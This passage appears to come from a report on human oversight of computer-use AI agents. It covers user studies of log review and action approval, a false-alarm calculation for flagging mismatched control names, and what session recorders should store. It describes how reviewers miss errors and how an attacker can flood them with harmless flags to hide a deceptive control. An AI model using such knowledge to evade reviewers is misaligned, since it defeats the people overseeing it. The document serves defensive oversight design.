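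That was one of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the last one, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were right. With an ordinary log and screenshots, they were correct 73% of the time and took nearly four minutes per answer. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they were correct 77% of the time, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The new display also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log.

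In an earlier study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Anyone reviewing a log with wrong names could make the same mistake. "Opened account page, clicked 'Pause plan'" looks like a reasonable way to pause a subscription, even if "Pause plan" is the wrong name for the button.

Hossain and colleagues tested approval before an action rather than review after it. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, decided whether to approve each of 12 actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke the user's rules.

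| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people took longer to read it and approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. The last two displays contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the one with a stated consequence had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the improvement may not be real. The details in this experiment were also correct. If a control has a wrong name, exact details will include it and could make an unsafe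 action look safer.

Yan had 113 people without software jobs supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Thirty-four of them had to approve or deny every action from a plain description. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole day, or about 8 seconds per action. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, but the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet only 35% of the time. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so an approval wasn't necessarily an oversight. These descriptions were accurate, and an approval based on a misleading one is even weaker evidence of what the user wanted.

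Watching the screen can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator on eight others, all on pages with manipulative designs. Under supervision, the share who avoided the manipulation rose for 10 of the 16 designs, stayed the same for four and fell for two. It rose from 33% to 80% for bad default settings, but was only 33% with supervision for hidden information. Participants tended to look at whatever the agent had chosen and miss the rest of the page. Some relied only on the agent's written plan, so they would have had no chance to notice a wrong label on the screen.

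*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see.

Extra checking doesn't help if the reviewer checks the wrong evidence. Rereading the log won't reveal that "Pause plan" is wrong, so the reviewer needs the screenshot or the request. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people supervising a coding agent. They tested the code and looked at its output, but not in a way that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not they were good at finding the defects in a task.

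Reviewers with fuller records can be consistent. The annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* were graduate students in AI who had the instructions, scoring rules, actions and screenshots. Pairs of them agreed in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent, on whether the agent had completed its task. But two annotators can agree and still be wrong if both believe the same wrong name.

### How many flags a session produces

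A program that compares names with labels can flag clicks for a person to check, but most of its flags will be harmless. The calculation below is for a session of 100 clicks. Every rate in it is an assumption:

- 3% of clicks are on a control with a mismatch. This lies within the rough range of 0.3% to 10% from web surveys.
- The program detects 80% of mismatches.
- It also flags 5% of the clicks that have no mismatch.
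- One mismatch in five gives a wrong idea of what the control does.
- Ten of the 100 clicks are consequential.
- These properties are independent of each other.

The number of flags is then:

flags = 100 × (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 2.4 + 4.85 = 7.25

A flag is serious if the click is consequential and the name gives a wrong idea of its effect:

serious flags = 100 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.048

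That is one serious flag in about 21 sessions, along with about 150 harmless ones. If the program checks only the ten consequential clicks, the number of flags falls to 0.725 per session, including all the serious ones. The reviewer then gets about 14 harmless flags for each serious one.

The table repeats the calculation for other mismatch rates.

| Clicks with a mismatch | Flags per session, all clicks | Harmless flags per serious one | Flags per session, consequential clicks only | Harmless flags per serious one |
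|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5.2 | about 1,090 | 0.5 | about 108 |
| 3% | 7.25 | about 150 | 0.7 | about 14 |
| 10% | 12.5 | about 77 | 1.25 | about 7 |

When mismatches are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a program that raised fewer false alarms would save more work than one that caught more mismatches.

Suppose a reviewer takes 39 seconds per flag, the median time for a decision with a full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At the 3% rate, the reviewer spends about 98 minutes for every serious flag if the program checks all clicks, and about 10 minutes if it checks only the consequential ones.

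Checking all ten consequential clicks by hand, flagged or not, would take about six and a half minutes per session, compared with 28 seconds for the restricted flags. But it would also cover the 20% of mismatches that the program misses, along with misleading added words and misnamed icons. The extra time seems worthwhile for sessions that involve payments or deletions. Flags are more useful for sessions where a mistake would do little harm.

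The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Someone who writes deceptive names has little reason to put one on a "Next page" link, so such names are probably concentrated on controls with serious consequences. If so, the restricted check would find more serious cases per flag than the table shows.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models oversight as a limited resource, because reviewers get tired, and argues that flagging too many cases for them can reduce safety. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer. For example, a site's owner could give dozens of harmless controls slightly wrong names to hide the one that matters. A reviewer who starts with the consequential clicks is less exposed to this.

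### What to record for each action

The procedure works only if the recorder has stored the evidence. The table lists what the recorder should store for each action, except the user's instructions, which it needs to store only once per session. The reading times are estimates.

| Item | What it helps to establish | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions, word for word | Whether the user allowed the action | Under a minute per session |
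| The model's exact input before the action | What the agent could know | Seconds with a link to the right line, minutes without one |
| Role, accessible name and the source of the name | The wording in the tree | A few seconds |
| A cropped screenshot from just before the click, with the click marked | The visible label | A few seconds |
| The full screenshot | Nearby warnings and text | Up to half a minute |
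| The request and the server's response | What the click did | A minute or more, and some technical knowledge |
| The address and text of the next page | The result, and whether the agent could notice it | Up to half a minute |
| The element's markup and the script that last changed it | Site fault or deception | Several minutes, but only for misleading names |
| The model's reasoning before the click | What the agent intended | Seconds to minutes, depending on length |

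Session records take little disk space but a lot of effort to read. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a set of recorded computer tasks, stores 166 hours of high-resolution screen video in 11.1 GB, or about 67 MB per hour. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the records of failed search agents averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, too much for the four annotators to read from start to finish without guidance. A language model first suggested where the errors might be, and the annotators checked each suggestion and could change or reject it.

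A recorder can reduce this cost by putting the essential facts in one entry and linking each line to its source. For the account page, the entry could look like this:

```
task     pause the subscription until June
input    accessibility tree, snapshot 14
name     "Pause plan" (from aria-label)
label    "Cancel plan" (from screenshot 14)
request  POST, action=cancel, accepted
result   "Your plan has ended"
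```

Some evidence suggests that a better layout saves time. Users understood agents' runs 38% faster with the viewer in *An Interface for Observing and Steering Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). But the clearer display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also made people more confident in wrong answers, so the entry should contain the two wordings and the result, without a green tick or a verdict. The recorder should take these facts from the browser and never from the agent's own account, a rule Hossain and colleagues built into their system.

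Requests and screenshots can contain passwords, card numbers and private messages. The recorder should mask these values but keep the field names, the request URL and any value that determines the action. For example, the reviewer needs to see `action=cancel` but not the card number.
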